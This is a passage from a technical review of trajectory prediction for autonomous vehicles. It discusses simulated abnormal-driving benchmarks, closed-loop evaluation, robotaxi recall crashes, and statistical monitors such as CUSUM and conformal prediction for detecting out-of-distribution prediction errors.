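*DeepAccident* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used US crash reports to design 12 types of collision at CARLA junctions. Two cars were placed so that they would reach the crossing point of their paths at about the same time, and simple rules controlled how they reacted to traffic. The dataset also includes scenes without a collision, but the main results pool all the scenes, so they do not show how much harder the collision scenes were than the normal ones. The predictors work from camera images, so an error may mean that the model did not detect a car.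 With one vehicle's cameras, the accident prediction score was 61.9. Adding cameras on three other vehicles and at the roadside raised it to 69.5.

R-U-MAAD, which places one simulated car in replayed Argoverse traffic, might be the easiest existing dataset to adapt. Wiederer and colleagues recorded both normal and abnormal sequences, and the simulated car replaces a real one whose path is also available. A predictor could therefore be tested on the real driver, a simulated car driven normally and a simulated car driven abnormally. Comparing the errors on the first two would show how much error the keyboard control and the vehicle model add. Some sequences would be too short, since the shortest last 1.7 seconds and an Argoverse predictor needs two seconds of history and three of future. The normal and abnormal sequences would also need to come from comparable scenes.

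### Whether simulated drivers react like real ones

Even a perfect paired experiment would measure degradation only among simulated drivers. Its result applies to real roads to the extent that real drivers would behave like the simulated ones, and researchers have no agreed way to check this. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) notes that the field has not agreed on what realistic simulation means in practice. It adds that models with excellent prediction accuracy can drive unsafely or unrealistically when they control simulated vehicles.

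Waymo's Sim Agents Challenge, a widely used test of realism, compares the statistics of simulated motion with those of recorded traffic. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) found that SUMO reached 86.9 percent of the best learned simulator's score with about 0.001 percent of its model size. This result is encouraging for studies that use SUMO for background traffic. But recorded traffic is mostly ordinary, so a good score is weak evidence that simulated drivers respond realistically to someone behaving strangely.

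*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested responses more directly. It replaced the ego vehicle's recorded path in 2,636 scenes from nuPlan with a different, drivable one, such as another turn, a lane change or an earlier stop. The chosen paths forced other drivers to respond but left them a reasonable way to avoid a crash. Six learned traffic models then controlled the other vehicles. The table gives the average number of vehicles per scene that were at fault in a collision with the ego vehicle. In the middle column, the traffic model also controlled the ego vehicle, as in Waymo's challenge.

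| Traffic model | Model also controls the ego vehicle | Ego vehicle takes a different path |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of the recording | – | 0.983 |
| CTG | 0.253 | 0.620 |
| VBD | 0.082 | 0.228 |
| MTR | 0.078 | 0.146 |
| CATK | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| SMART | 0.013 | 0.142 |
| TrajTok | 0.010 | 0.141 |

The learned models did react, and the best of them avoided about 86 percent of the collisions that happened when the other vehicles simply repeated their recorded paths. However, the three models closest to recorded traffic had 11 to 15 times as many collisions when they no longer controlled the ego vehicle, partly because the researchers chose paths that would create conflicts. MTR is clearer evidence that similarity to recorded driving was a poor guide to how well a model reacted. It had the largest distance error of the six models when it controlled every vehicle, 2.55 metres against 0.80 for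 CATK, yet it had almost as few collisions as CATK when the ego vehicle departed from the recording.

The tests in ReactSim-Bench used an unexpected ego vehicle, but an unexpected human driver would create much the same problem. If the simulated cars around a wrong-way driver react too little, they will keep moving steadily when real drivers would brake or swerve. Constant-velocity predictions will then score too well, and a model that predicts realistic braking will score too poorly. Rule-based reactions can produce the opposite distortion. The drivers in SIREN-Bench who pull over all have the same target speed of 15 km/h, whereas real drivers vary and some don't notice the siren. A predictor could fail on such traffic because the reaction is artificial, just as easily as because it is hard to predict.

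ReactSim-Bench also showed that traffic generally reacted better when the models updated their plans more often, at least at rates above once a second. Studies of abnormal driving that use learned traffic models should therefore state the update rate, because it can change the behaviour the predictor must forecast.

### Recognising the scene instead of the behaviour

Simulation can also make a model look better than it is. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) trained a planner on about 500,000 samples of a rule-based expert driving in CARLA, then moved objects around to see what the planner had learned. In a scenario where a parked car pulls out in front of the ego vehicle, the planner slowed down before the parked car had moved. The arrangement of parked cars in this scenario occurs nowhere else in CARLA, so the planner could recognise the scene and expect the cut-in.

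The shortcut led to a collision. CARLA uses the ego vehicle's speed to set when the parked car pulls out, so when the planner braked early, the car pulled out later than in any training example. The researchers moved the ego vehicle closer in steps to test the planner in this unfamiliar position. At distances below 6 metres, the planner chose to drive on at 36 km/h, past a car that was about to pull out.

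The planner had learned a similar shortcut for roadworks. When Gerstenecker and colleagues moved the obstacle to the opposite lane, the planner still steered as if the obstacle were in its own lane. It did not react when they removed the traffic cones but left the warning sign.

The PlanT 2.0 paper cautions that some of the planner's failures may be specific to CARLA's scenarios or to the expert it copied. A trajectory predictor trained on the same scenes could still learn the same shortcut and appear to predict cut-ins very well. The models in SIREN-Bench could not have done this because they had never trained on CARLA. Retraining them on simulated traffic would make that traffic more familiar, but it could also let them memorise scenes.

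Such memorisation would show up in the normal runs of a paired experiment if the parked cars stood in the same places and none pulled out, because a predictor that had memorised the scene would still forecast a cut-in. Testing on a town the predictor has never seen would also help. When Gerstenecker and colleagues left one town out of the training data, their planner's driving score there fell from 28.6 to 13.4, although the remaining data was also less varied, which may explain part of the fall.

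## When a wrong prediction leads to a wrong manoeuvre

The error figures from simulated traffic measure how far predictions were from the true paths. A prediction affects safety only through how the ego vehicle responds to it, and two predictions with the same error in metres can lead to very different driving.

### Two errors of three metres

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h). Another car is 20 metres ahead in the lane to its right, moving at 4 m/s. The lane centres are 3.5 metres apart and both cars are 1.8 metres wide. The ego vehicle will catch up with the slower car in two seconds.

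| Predicted position of the slow car | What the car does | Final error | What the ego vehicle does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m to the left, in the ego vehicle's path | Stays in its lane | 3 m | Brakes for nothing |
| 3 m to the right, away from the path | Stays in its lane | 3 m | Passes normally |
| In its lane | Moves 3 m left, into the path | 3 m | Brakes too late and may hit the car |
| In its lane | Moves 3 m right, away from the path | 3 m | Passes normally |

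In the first row, the ego vehicle has to slow by 10 m/s before the 20-metre gap closes, which requires braking at 2.5 m/s² or more. Needless braking is also risky. In Las Vegas in April 2024, a test vehicle from the robotaxi company Zoox braked harder than necessary for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcycle that was speeding up, apparently to overtake, hit the test vehicle from behind.

ADE and FDE treat all four rows alike. Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, proposed giving more weight to errors that would change the ego vehicle's plan. They learn a cost function from examples of driving, with terms for progress towards the goal, control effort and closeness to others. They then calculate how strongly that cost reacts to small changes in another vehicle's predicted position. In a simulated head-on encounter, two forecasts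 had exactly the same ADE and FDE. The sensitivity was 0.90 for the forecast that veered into the ego vehicle's path and 0.21 for the one that steered away. In this example, each error is multiplied by

$$w=1+\max(0,\;g_{\text{predicted}}-g_{\text{actual}}),$$

where $g$ is the sensitivity for the predicted or the actual path. With an actual value of 0.57, the weights are 1.33 and 1.

This weight adds a penalty for false alarms but not for the most dangerous case in the table, where a car moves into the ego vehicle's path after being predicted to stay away. In that case, $g_{\text{predicted}}$ will usually be the smaller of the two, so the weight stays at 1.

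*Not All Errors Matter* (2026) shows, in a controlled planning task unrelated to driving, that a model with a larger total error can succeed more often. A model with a total error of 0.080, all in quantities the planner did not need, succeeded in 97 percent of runs. A model with a total error of 0.059, mostly in quantities the planner did need, succeeded in 85 percent.

### What open-loop tests leave out

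An open-loop test only compares a forecast with a recording. In a closed-loop test, the ego vehicle acts on the forecast, and the next forecast starts from the resulting situation.

The planner's choices also affect the result. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) connected several predictors to two planners in nuPlan. They chose 50 scenes in which the ego vehicle and another road user would reach the same point within three seconds of each other. One planner used only the most probable mode for each vehicle. The other, a contingency planner, prepared separate plans for different modes but started them all identically, so that it could delay choosing between them. For comparison, an "oracle" supplied every road user's true future path.

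The table gives each predictor's error on recordings like those it was trained on, then its collision rate and nuPlan driving score (1 is best) with each planner.

| Predictor | minADE, best of six | Single-mode planner | Contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0 m | 12%, 0.746 | 2%, 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 0.50 m | 14%, 0.654 | 6%, 0.837 |
| MTR | 0.60 m | 12%, 0.697 | 8%, 0.818 |
| AutoBot | 0.60 m | 14%, 0.585 | 8%, 0.790 |
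| MTR-Mini | 0.64 m | 16%, 0.697 | 2%, 0.850 |

Even with perfect forecasts, the single-mode planner collided in 6 of the 50 scenes, while the contingency planner collided in one. Wayformer had the smallest prediction error of the learned models, but MTR-Mini, which has 86 percent fewer parameters than MTR, produced better driving with both planners. A simple predictor that ignored the map and other traffic matched MTR's score of 0.697 with the single-mode planner, but had the lowest score, 0.748, with the contingency planner. The collision rates are too coarse to rank the learned models, because a single scene changes a rate by two percentage points.

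Other road users in these tests repeated their recorded paths. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (Yadav and Meisen, 2026) points out that an ego vehicle can exploit this by waiting for a merging gap that is certain to appear. On a real road, the other driver might close the gap.

*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested eight predictors with two planners in simulations where other road users reacted to the ego vehicle. The tests used SUMMIT, a simulator of crowded city traffic built on CARLA, and scored driving by safety, comfort and speed. A predictor's ADE on fixed recordings from the simulator did not correlate significantly with how well the ego vehicle drove. With the more sophisticated planner, the vehicle tended to drive better when the predictor had larger errors on those recordings.

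ADE tracked driving performance much better when Tran and colleagues measured it during the closed-loop runs. They conclude that what they call the dynamics gap explains 77 percent of the mismatch with one planner and 70 percent with the other. The gap arises because each predictor makes the ego vehicle act differently, which changes how other road users behave. By the same method, allowing for several modes explains another 70 percent with the simpler planner. The total is then well over 100 percent, so these percentages are not shares of a whole. A correlation across eight predictors can also change a lot if one of them does unusually well or badly.

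In a closed-loop test, prediction is repeated, so a later forecast can correct an earlier mistake. But forecasts that jump between modes can make the ego vehicle alternately brake and accelerate. Bouzidi and colleagues measured this inconsistency as the distance between two successive forecasts for the same future moment, divided by the target's speed. AutoBot was about twice as inconsistent as MTR and led to the worst driving with the single-mode planner. The contingency planner seemed less sensitive to such jumps. Tran and colleagues found only a weak link between consistency and driving performance. Much of the evidence for a stronger link comes from AutoBot and its smaller version, so it is still unclear how strong the link is.

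Slow predictions can also harm driving more than inaccurate ones. When Tran and colleagues ran the simulator in real time, constant-velocity prediction, which takes a thousandth of a second, led to a driving score of 0.753. LaneGCN took 24 times as long and led to a score of 0.637. When they slowed the simulation to a thirtieth of real time, the scores were 0.761 with constant velocity and 0.742 with LaneGCN.

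### Accuracy in quiet scenes, diversity in critical ones

Da, Isele and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, propose a score that takes account of the scene. On a quiet road, they argue, a predictor should be accurate. At a busy junction, it should also cover the different things that drivers might do. Their score, ED-Eva, is

$$\text{Score}=P_c\cdot\text{GAD}+(1-P_c)\cdot(-\text{ADE}),$$

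where $P_c$ is the estimated probability that the scene is critical. A small neural network estimates it from 15 time steps of motion by the ego vehicle and its neighbours. In tests on held-out simulated scenes, the network had a precision of 89 percent.

GAD measures how widely the predicted positions are spread out:

$$\text{GAD}=\frac{1}{NT}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sqrt{\det\Sigma_t^{(n)}}.$$

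Here $N$ is the number of predictions, $T$ is the number of time steps, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma_t^{(n)}$ describes the scatter of positions at time $t$. The square root of its determinant is proportional to the area of an ellipse drawn around those positions.

Suppose predictor A has an ADE of 1 metre and a GAD of 0.3, while predictor B has an ADE of 4 metres and a GAD of 3. In a quiet scene with $P_c=0.1$, A scores higher, with −0.87 against −3.3 for B. In a critical scene with $P_c=0.9$, B scores higher, with 2.3 against 0.17 for A. Preferring B in the critical scene is reasonable if its paths cover the plausible manoeuvres, but GAD does not measure whether they do, and paths scattered over the pavement would earn the same reward. The formula also adds an area to a distance, so switching from metres to feet would change their relative weight.

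For the closed-loop test, Da and colleagues used 9,059 nuScenes scenes and three predictors trained on Waymo data. A Frenet-coordinate planner received six predicted paths for each vehicle. They then correlated each way of scoring the predictions with driving performance, which combined collisions, jerk and travel time.

| Score | MTR | AutoBot | Wayformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone (−ADE) | −0.34 | −0.37 | −0.40 |
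| Diversity alone (GAD) | −0.59 | +0.61 | −0.59 |
| ED-Eva | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.18 |

ED-Eva was the only score that correlated positively with driving performance for all three predictors, but it accounted for only 3 to 7 percent of the variation in performance. Its correlation with collisions was weaker, between −0.11 and −0.16.

The negative values for accuracy mean that the ego vehicle drove better in scenes with larger prediction errors. The errors probably did not improve the driving. Fast traffic produces larger errors in metres and shorter travel times, which may explain much of the pattern.

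Each correlation compares scenes driven with the same predictor, so it does not show that ED-Eva can be used to pick the better of two predictors, which is what Da and colleagues want it for. Testing that requires comparing average score with average driving performance across many predictors, and three are too few.

### Eight driving systems in CARLA

*Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (Atasever, Reina Corona and colleagues, 2025) tested a trajectory predictor as part of a complete driving system, combining MTR with model predictive control. MTR, trained on Waymo data, predicted eight seconds of motion for the ego vehicle and its seven nearest neighbours. The controller used the first part of those predictions to choose steering and acceleration, and penalised coming close to the other vehicles' predicted positions.

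They compared this system with seven others on the same CARLA benchmark. The driving score for a route is the percentage completed multiplied by an infraction factor,

$$P=\frac{1}{1+\sum_j c_j n_j},$$

where $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$ and $c_j$ is their weight. A route without infractions has a factor of 1. The table gives averages over four sets of routes.

| System | Main input | Driving score | Route completed | Infraction factor |
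|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact simulator data | 75.1 | 97.1% | 0.77 |
| CaRL | Exact simulator data | 74.4 | 84.7% | 0.87 |
| PDM-Lite | Exact simulator data | 72.0 | 96.4% | 0.76 |
| TF++ | Camera and laser scanner | 53.6 | 70.5% | 0.69 |
| Diffusion-Planner | Map and vehicle histories | 27.6 | 52.9% | 0.55 |
| InterFuser | Cameras and laser scanner | 25.4 | 54.3% | 0.45 |
| TCP | Camera | 21.9 | 48.4% | 0.44 |
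| MTR with control | Map and vehicle histories | 20.4 | 89.8% | 0.20 |

The system built on MTR completed nearly 90 percent of its routes, yet it had the lowest driving score because of its many infractions. Atasever and colleagues blame the controller, which did not include all the traffic rules. That is plausible, but they report neither MTR's prediction errors nor a run with perfect forecasts, so it is unknown how much wrong predictions contributed.

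Two of the benchmark's situations involve another driver who fails to give way at a junction. When the other vehicle took priority, the MTR system scored 40, against 87 for PDM-Lite and 100 for PlanT 2.0, TF++ and InterFuser. When the other vehicle ran a red light, the best score was 33 and the MTR system scored 9. A system can score low without crashing. Four systems committed no infractions in the red-light situation but completed only 14.6 percent of the route. They may have stopped and never set off again.

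### The Cruise crash of June 2022

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, describes a crash in San Francisco on 3 June 2022. One of Cruise's driverless cars was making an unprotected left turn, across oncoming traffic without a green arrow. An oncoming car was travelling at about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane for buses and right turns. The robotaxi's software predicted that this car would turn right, into the robotaxi's path, and braked hard in the middle of the turn. The other car instead left the turning lane, went straight on and hit the right rear side of the robotaxi. The crash injured two people, according to *GM startup Cruise recalls and revises self-driving software after crash* (Shepardson, 2022).

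The prediction was consistent with the lane markings, but the car's speed was evidence against it. With the friction coefficient of 0.7 that Bahari and colleagues used for their altered roads, a car can take a corner of 10-metre radius at no more than 8.3 m/s (19 mph). Braking from 40 mph to that speed, as hard as that friction allows, would take about 18 metres. If the car was closer than that to such a corner, it could not have made the turn. Cruise does not give the corner's radius or the car's distance from it at the moment of the prediction, so the turn may still have been possible.

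The robotaxi had two options, and the better one depended on what the other driver would do.

| | The car turns right | The car goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| The robotaxi continues | Severe front-end collision, in Cruise's judgement | The robotaxi may clear the junction in time |
| The robotaxi brakes | No collision | The car hits the robotaxi's side |

Let $p$ be the probability that the car turns, $C_f$ the harm from a front-end collision and $C_s$ the harm from a side collision. If continuing is safe when the car goes straight, braking is the better choice when

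$$p\,C_f>(1-p)\,C_s.$$

If a front-end collision is twice as harmful, the robotaxi should brake whenever $p$ exceeds one third. A predictor that included the straight path as a mode with a probability of only 10 percent would have had a good minFDE but still made the robotaxi brake.

The police found the speeding driver mostly at fault. Cruise temporarily stopped its cars from making unprotected left turns, and on 6 July it updated the software in all 80 affected vehicles. It says the new version would have taken a different path and avoided the crash. Cruise's original filing, the *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), adds that the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, suggested informing the public through a recall notice. But Shepardson reports that NHTSA said the law required the filing.

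Cruise counted one such event in over 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns. If the turns were independent, a single event would be consistent with a true rate between about one in 22,000 and one in five million. The count also leaves out wrong predictions that ended harmlessly, so it does not show how often the software misjudged cars in turning lanes.

### A test that could have revealed the fault

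Simulating ordinary traffic would have been an unreliable way to find this fault. If the true rate were one in 123,560 left turns, a realistic simulation of that many turns would have a 37 percent chance of containing no such event. A designer would have had to create the situation deliberately, with a speeding car in the turning lane reaching the junction while the ego vehicle is mid-turn. The car would have to turn right in some runs and go straight in others after the same history. Simulated drivers that always obey lane markings would never go straight from that lane.

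The test would also have needed Cruise's complete driving software, because the hard braking came from a safety feature that Cruise calls the reflexive planner. An open-loop test of the predictor would have recorded an error in metres but no collision, and a closed-loop test with a different planner might also have missed the problem.

The other car changed course after the robotaxi braked. Cruise does not say whether the other driver was reacting to the robotaxi, so the test would need some runs in which the other car responds to the ego vehicle and some in which it does not. The results should include where the ego vehicle stopped and how close the two cars came.

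*CrashDojo* (2026) describes closed-loop tests that could represent much of this. Each test fixes the starting scene, the vehicle that causes the conflict, the type of accident, and settings for geometry, timing and intensity. A traffic model then steers that vehicle towards the conflict in short stretches, accounting for what the ego vehicle is doing. Whether a crash follows depends on the ego vehicle's response. Someone would still have to think to include a driver who goes straight on from a turning lane.

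### Later mispredictions on the road

On 11 December 2023, a Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was driving straight along a central turning lane, and the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A second Waymo robotaxi hit the same pickup a few minutes later. Both collisions happened at low relative speeds and injured nobody. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which covers 444 vehicles, says the software may have wrongly predicted the towed vehicle's motion.

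Waymo does not explain why, but a vehicle that faces one way and moves another resembles the wrong-heading fault that Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues simulated. Robotaxis with the same software are also likely to make the same mistake, so one unusual vehicle can cause several crashes, as the second collision shows.

On 8 April 2025, a car in Las Vegas crept out of a driveway towards the lane of a Zoox robotaxi, then stopped. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributes the crash that followed to an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would continue into the lane. *Amazon's Zoox Recalls Robotaxis After Software-Linked Crash* (Goytia, 2025) reports that the robotaxi slowed and steered in response. The two vehicles collided, but no one was injured. Within two days, Zoox had used simulation and other analysis to establish that the fault occurred only above 40 mph.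 Finding it before the crash would have required a test in which a car crept towards the lane and stopped as the robotaxi approached at high speed.

In both the Cruise and Zoox crashes, the software predicted a conflict that did not happen, as in the first row of the three-metre example. A planner can allow for such a mistake more easily if the predictor's confidence is realistic. In planning tests based on recordings of pedestrians, *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) found higher success rates when the predictors' confidence was better calibrated. Small improvements in calibration made no noticeable difference, and a lower ADE did not necessarily lead to better planning.

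Several recall reports from 2026 describe other kinds of fault. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes robotaxis that slowed for flooded lanes but did not stop, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes robotaxis that drove into motorway construction zones. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* describes a robotaxi that entered a fire scene hidden by smoke.

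A case involving Avride, another autonomous driving company, is more relevant. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2026 after identifying 16 crashes, and Avride recalled 223 vehicles in August. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, the software could change lanes without yielding or keeping a safe distance from other vehicles. Wrong predictions could cause this, but so could a planner that accepts gaps that are too small, and the recall description does not give the cause.

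## Noticing abnormal behaviour while driving

Soon after forecasting another car's path, the ego vehicle can start comparing the forecast with the car's actual path. One bad forecast is weak evidence of abnormal behaviour, because ordinary drivers are sometimes hard to predict. A run of bad forecasts suggests that the car is behaving in a way the predictor did not learn, and the ego vehicle could respond by slowing down or leaving more room.

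### The cumulative-sum test

Engineers have long used the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, to detect this kind of lasting change in quality control. It needs two probability distributions for the prediction error, $f$ for normal driving and $g$ for abnormal driving. Each new error $e_t$ adds its log-likelihood ratio to a running sum:

$$S_t=\max\left(0,\;S_{t-1}+\ln\frac{g(e_t)}{f(e_t)}\right),\qquad S_0=0.$$

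The ratio is positive when the error is more likely in abnormal driving than in normal driving. The sum never falls below zero, so a long period of accurate forecasts cannot delay a later alarm. The alarm sounds when the sum reaches a threshold $b$.

Suppose errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1 metre in normal driving and 3 metres in abnormal driving, and a standard deviation of 1 metre in both. Each step then adds

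$$\frac{(e-1)^2-(e-3)^2}{2}=2e-4,$$

so errors above 2 metres raise the sum and smaller ones lower it.

| Step | Error | Added | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 m | −2.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 m | −1.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.1 m | +2.2 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 2.8 m | +1.6 | 3.8 |

With a threshold of 3, the alarm sounds at the fourth step, while a threshold of 5 would require at least one more large error.

A higher threshold $b$ means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) cites the standard result that the average time to a false alarm is at least $e^b$ steps and that, for high thresholds, the delay is roughly $b$ divided by the average amount an abnormal error adds. That amount is 2 in this example.

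| Threshold | Average steps to a false alarm | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | At least 20 | 1.5 steps |
| 7 | At least 1,100 | 3.5 steps |
| 14 | At least 1.2 million | 7 steps |

At ten forecasts a second, raising the threshold from 7 to 14 lengthens the guaranteed average time between false alarms from under two minutes to about 33 hours, and adds a third of a second to the detection delay. But this result assumes the errors are independent. Forecasts made a tenth of a second apart cover almost the same future, so one unexpected but harmless lane change can produce a long run of large errors. False alarms could therefore be much more frequent in practice.

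Guo and colleagues tested CUSUM on recorded traffic with small adversarial changes to vehicles' histories. On the ApolloScape data, these changes raised the average error of the GRIP++ predictor from 1.68 to 4.15 metres. With all detectors set to the same false-alarm level, CUSUM took 3 steps to detect the change using detailed models of both error distributions, and 8 using only their means and variances. A test that compares each error with the recent average took 15 steps, and a chi-square test took 50. The paper's claim of 95 percent faster detection seems to come from the comparison with the chi-square test. In a single run with a threshold of 7, the alarm came 14 steps after the change.

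The distribution of abnormal errors will rarely be known in advance, but a detector can use the assumption that abnormal driving shifts the normal distribution upwards by some amount $\kappa$. In the example above, each step then adds $\kappa(e-1)-\kappa^2/2$. If the true shift is 2.5 metres, the average addition is 2 for $\kappa=1$, zero for $\kappa=5$ and −25 for $\kappa=10$. If $\kappa$ is set too high, the detector may therefore never respond to the true shift. In a test by Guo and colleagues, a detector with $\kappa=1$ detected a true shift of 2.5, while detectors with $\kappa=5$ and $\kappa=10$ failed.

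### Errors that are often high in normal traffic

Ordinary CUSUM treats normal errors as coming from one unchanging distribution. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, found that normal errors fall into a low-error and a high-error state, and that traffic switches between them. The high-error state accounted for 6 percent of errors for the predictor GRIP++ on the NGSIM highway recordings, and 42 percent for another predictor, FQA, on ApolloScape's city traffic. A single threshold low enough for a quiet road would cause constant false alarms at a busy junction.

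The detector, Mode-Aware CUSUM, estimates which state most probably produced each error. (The "modes" are these two states, not alternative futures.) It compares the error with normal errors in that state, and keeps a separate sum and threshold for each state. Each threshold adapts to the spread of the last 50 errors in its state. However, if a driver starts weaving on a quiet road and errors rise to the level typical of a busy junction, the detector may misclassify this as an ordinary change of state.

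The table shows how well the detector performed with different amounts of knowledge about abnormal errors. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random abnormal case higher than a random normal one, so guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

| Knowledge of abnormal errors | Delay | False-alarm rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | 8.2 steps | 0.034 | 0.95 |
| Mean and variance | 9.1 steps | 0.036 | 0.93 |
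| None | 12.4 steps | 0.035 | 0.90 |

Guo and Su define the false-alarm rate as one divided by the average number of steps to a false alarm. By that definition, a rate of 0.035 means a false alarm about every 29 steps, or every three seconds at ten steps a second. False alarms were much rarer in their tests on long synthetic sequences. When the states switched with fixed probabilities, their method averaged about 2,200 steps to a false alarm, which is still less than four minutes, with a detection delay of 11.2 steps. Ordinary CUSUM averaged 1,200 steps, with a delay of 18.7. The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile unless the rate of 0.035 counts something else.

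The average precision was 0.11 with GRIP++ and 0.20 with FQA. That is more than double the result for ordinary CUSUM, but false alarms would still usually outnumber correct ones.

### A monitor with guarantees

In *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, Guo and Su (2026) model prediction errors with a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes with fixed probabilities and each state produces its own distribution of errors. The estimated chance of switching states at any step ranged from 0.15 for cars following each other on a highway to 0.91 in areas full of pedestrians.

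Their monitor looks at pairs of consecutive errors, so it can notice a change in how errors follow one another as well as a change in their size. It groups the pairs into blocks of 50 steps and measures the distance $D_k$ between block $k$ and the pairs found in normal data. It then accumulates these distances as CUSUM does:

$$W_k=\max(0,\;W_{k-1}+D_k-\zeta).$$

The offset $\zeta$ should make the sum fall on average in normal traffic. Guo and Su set it to 0.05, which they describe as the average distance for normal blocks. If the offset were exactly that average, the sum would not tend to fall and chance variation would eventually trigger a false alarm, so a slightly higher offset would be safer.

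They prove that the detection delay grows at most in proportion to the threshold, while the average time to a false alarm grows exponentially with it. The proofs assume that

- normal and abnormal errors each follow a hidden Markov model in which every switch between states is possible;
- the reference data describes normal errors accurately;
- abnormal error pairs differ from normal ones by more than $\zeta$;
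- the change lasts until the alarm sounds.

The last assumption is more reasonable when a predictor has entered an unfamiliar city than when a car swerves for two seconds. The guarantees also cover only prediction errors, so a car driving the wrong way at a steady speed may cause no alarm because its path may be easy to predict for a few seconds.

The next table compares the monitor with Mode-Aware CUSUM, using GRIP++. As in the R-U-MAAD results, the false-alarm rates are for a threshold that catches 95 percent of abnormal cases.

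| Data | AUROC, new monitor | AUROC, Mode-Aware | False alarms, new monitor | False alarms, Mode-Aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM (highway) | 0.93 | 0.88 | 24% | 36% |
| nuScenes (city) | 0.89 | 0.82 | 31% | 43% |
| ApolloScape (dense city) | 0.84 | 0.77 | 39% | 51% |

The new monitor did better than the other one everywhere, but both did worst in dense city traffic. Combining different kinds of traffic can also inflate an AUROC. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) studied monitors designed to detect errors in heading. Using only the driving command to predict these errors gave an AUROC of 0.795, because they are common in turns and rare on straight roads. Within sharp turns, every monitor performed close to chance.

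The new monitor's delay was 17.5 steps, against 26.9 for Mode-Aware CUSUM. These figures are hard to interpret. If blocks of 50 steps do not overlap, a change at the start of a block cannot cause an alarm until 50 steps later, so the tests may have used overlapping blocks. Guo and Su also give the mean time to a false alarm here as about 2, without a unit. If that is a base-10 logarithm, as in their earlier paper, it means about 100 steps, or ten seconds at ten steps a second. When the abnormal distribution was unknown, a CUSUM with a well-chosen minimum shift was just as fast as the new monitor, with a delay of 16.4 steps against 16.7.

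All three CUSUM studies created their abnormal cases by slightly altering recorded histories. In the latest study, the average change was half a metre. Guo and Su describe such changes as the visible effect of hazards like emergency vehicles cutting in, but a real cut-in moves a car much further. R-U-MAAD would allow a more direct test, because its annotators marked when each abnormal behaviour began.

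### Scoring a scene by its largest error

CUSUM detects sustained error, but *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models* reports that short peaks in error are more informative when searching recordings for dangerous scenes. A transformer learned to predict 2.5 seconds of motion for a car and up to six neighbours on a freeway. For each vehicle and moment, the residual was the position error plus half the speed error. The researchers then compared ways of combining all the residuals in a scene into one score.

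The largest residual correlated most strongly with ordinary measures of danger. Its rank correlation was 0.31 with harsh closing and −0.24 with the shortest time-to-collision, compared with 0.09 and −0.09 for the average residual. These correlations are modest, which is partly to be expected, since a car can drive strangely without endangering anyone.

The method flagged 2,832 scenes, including 388 that both a time-to-collision rule and a detector using four physical measurements missed. In one of these, a car drifted sideways and the driver behind braked abruptly, although the time-to-collision never became very short. The researchers set the expected share of anomalous scenes at 15 percent, so the total flagged is not itself a finding. Without labels, they could not measure how many of the 388 were false alarms. The method also scores scenes only after they have ended, so it is better suited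 to finding test cases than to use in a moving vehicle.

### Widening the forecast under shift

A vehicle can make its forecasts less precise when they start to fail, instead of raising an alarm. Conformal prediction puts a region around each forecast that should contain the true position with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent. In the simplest version, the researcher collects forecast errors on separate calibration data and uses a high quantile as the region's radius. With 99 calibration errors and a target of 90 percent, the radius is the 90th smallest error.

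The guarantee holds only if new traffic resembles the calibration data. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) calibrated regions on nuScenes vehicles driving straight, then tested them on vehicles that were turning. The regions contained the true path only 67 percent of the time, and a version that allowed for the shift restored coverage to 90.5 percent. A shift can also make regions too large. In *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026), regions calibrated on slow traffic covered 99.8 percent of fast vehicles, whose paths were straighter. A planner that avoided such large regions would drive more cautiously than necessary.

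Huang, He and Miao (2025), in *CUQDS*, adjust the size of the region as the vehicle drives. A statistical model estimates the standard deviation of each forecast, and the method multiplies it by a factor $q_t$ to get the distance from the forecast to the edge of the region. After each forecast, the factor changes to

$$q_t=q_{t-1}+\eta(\bar E-\alpha),$$

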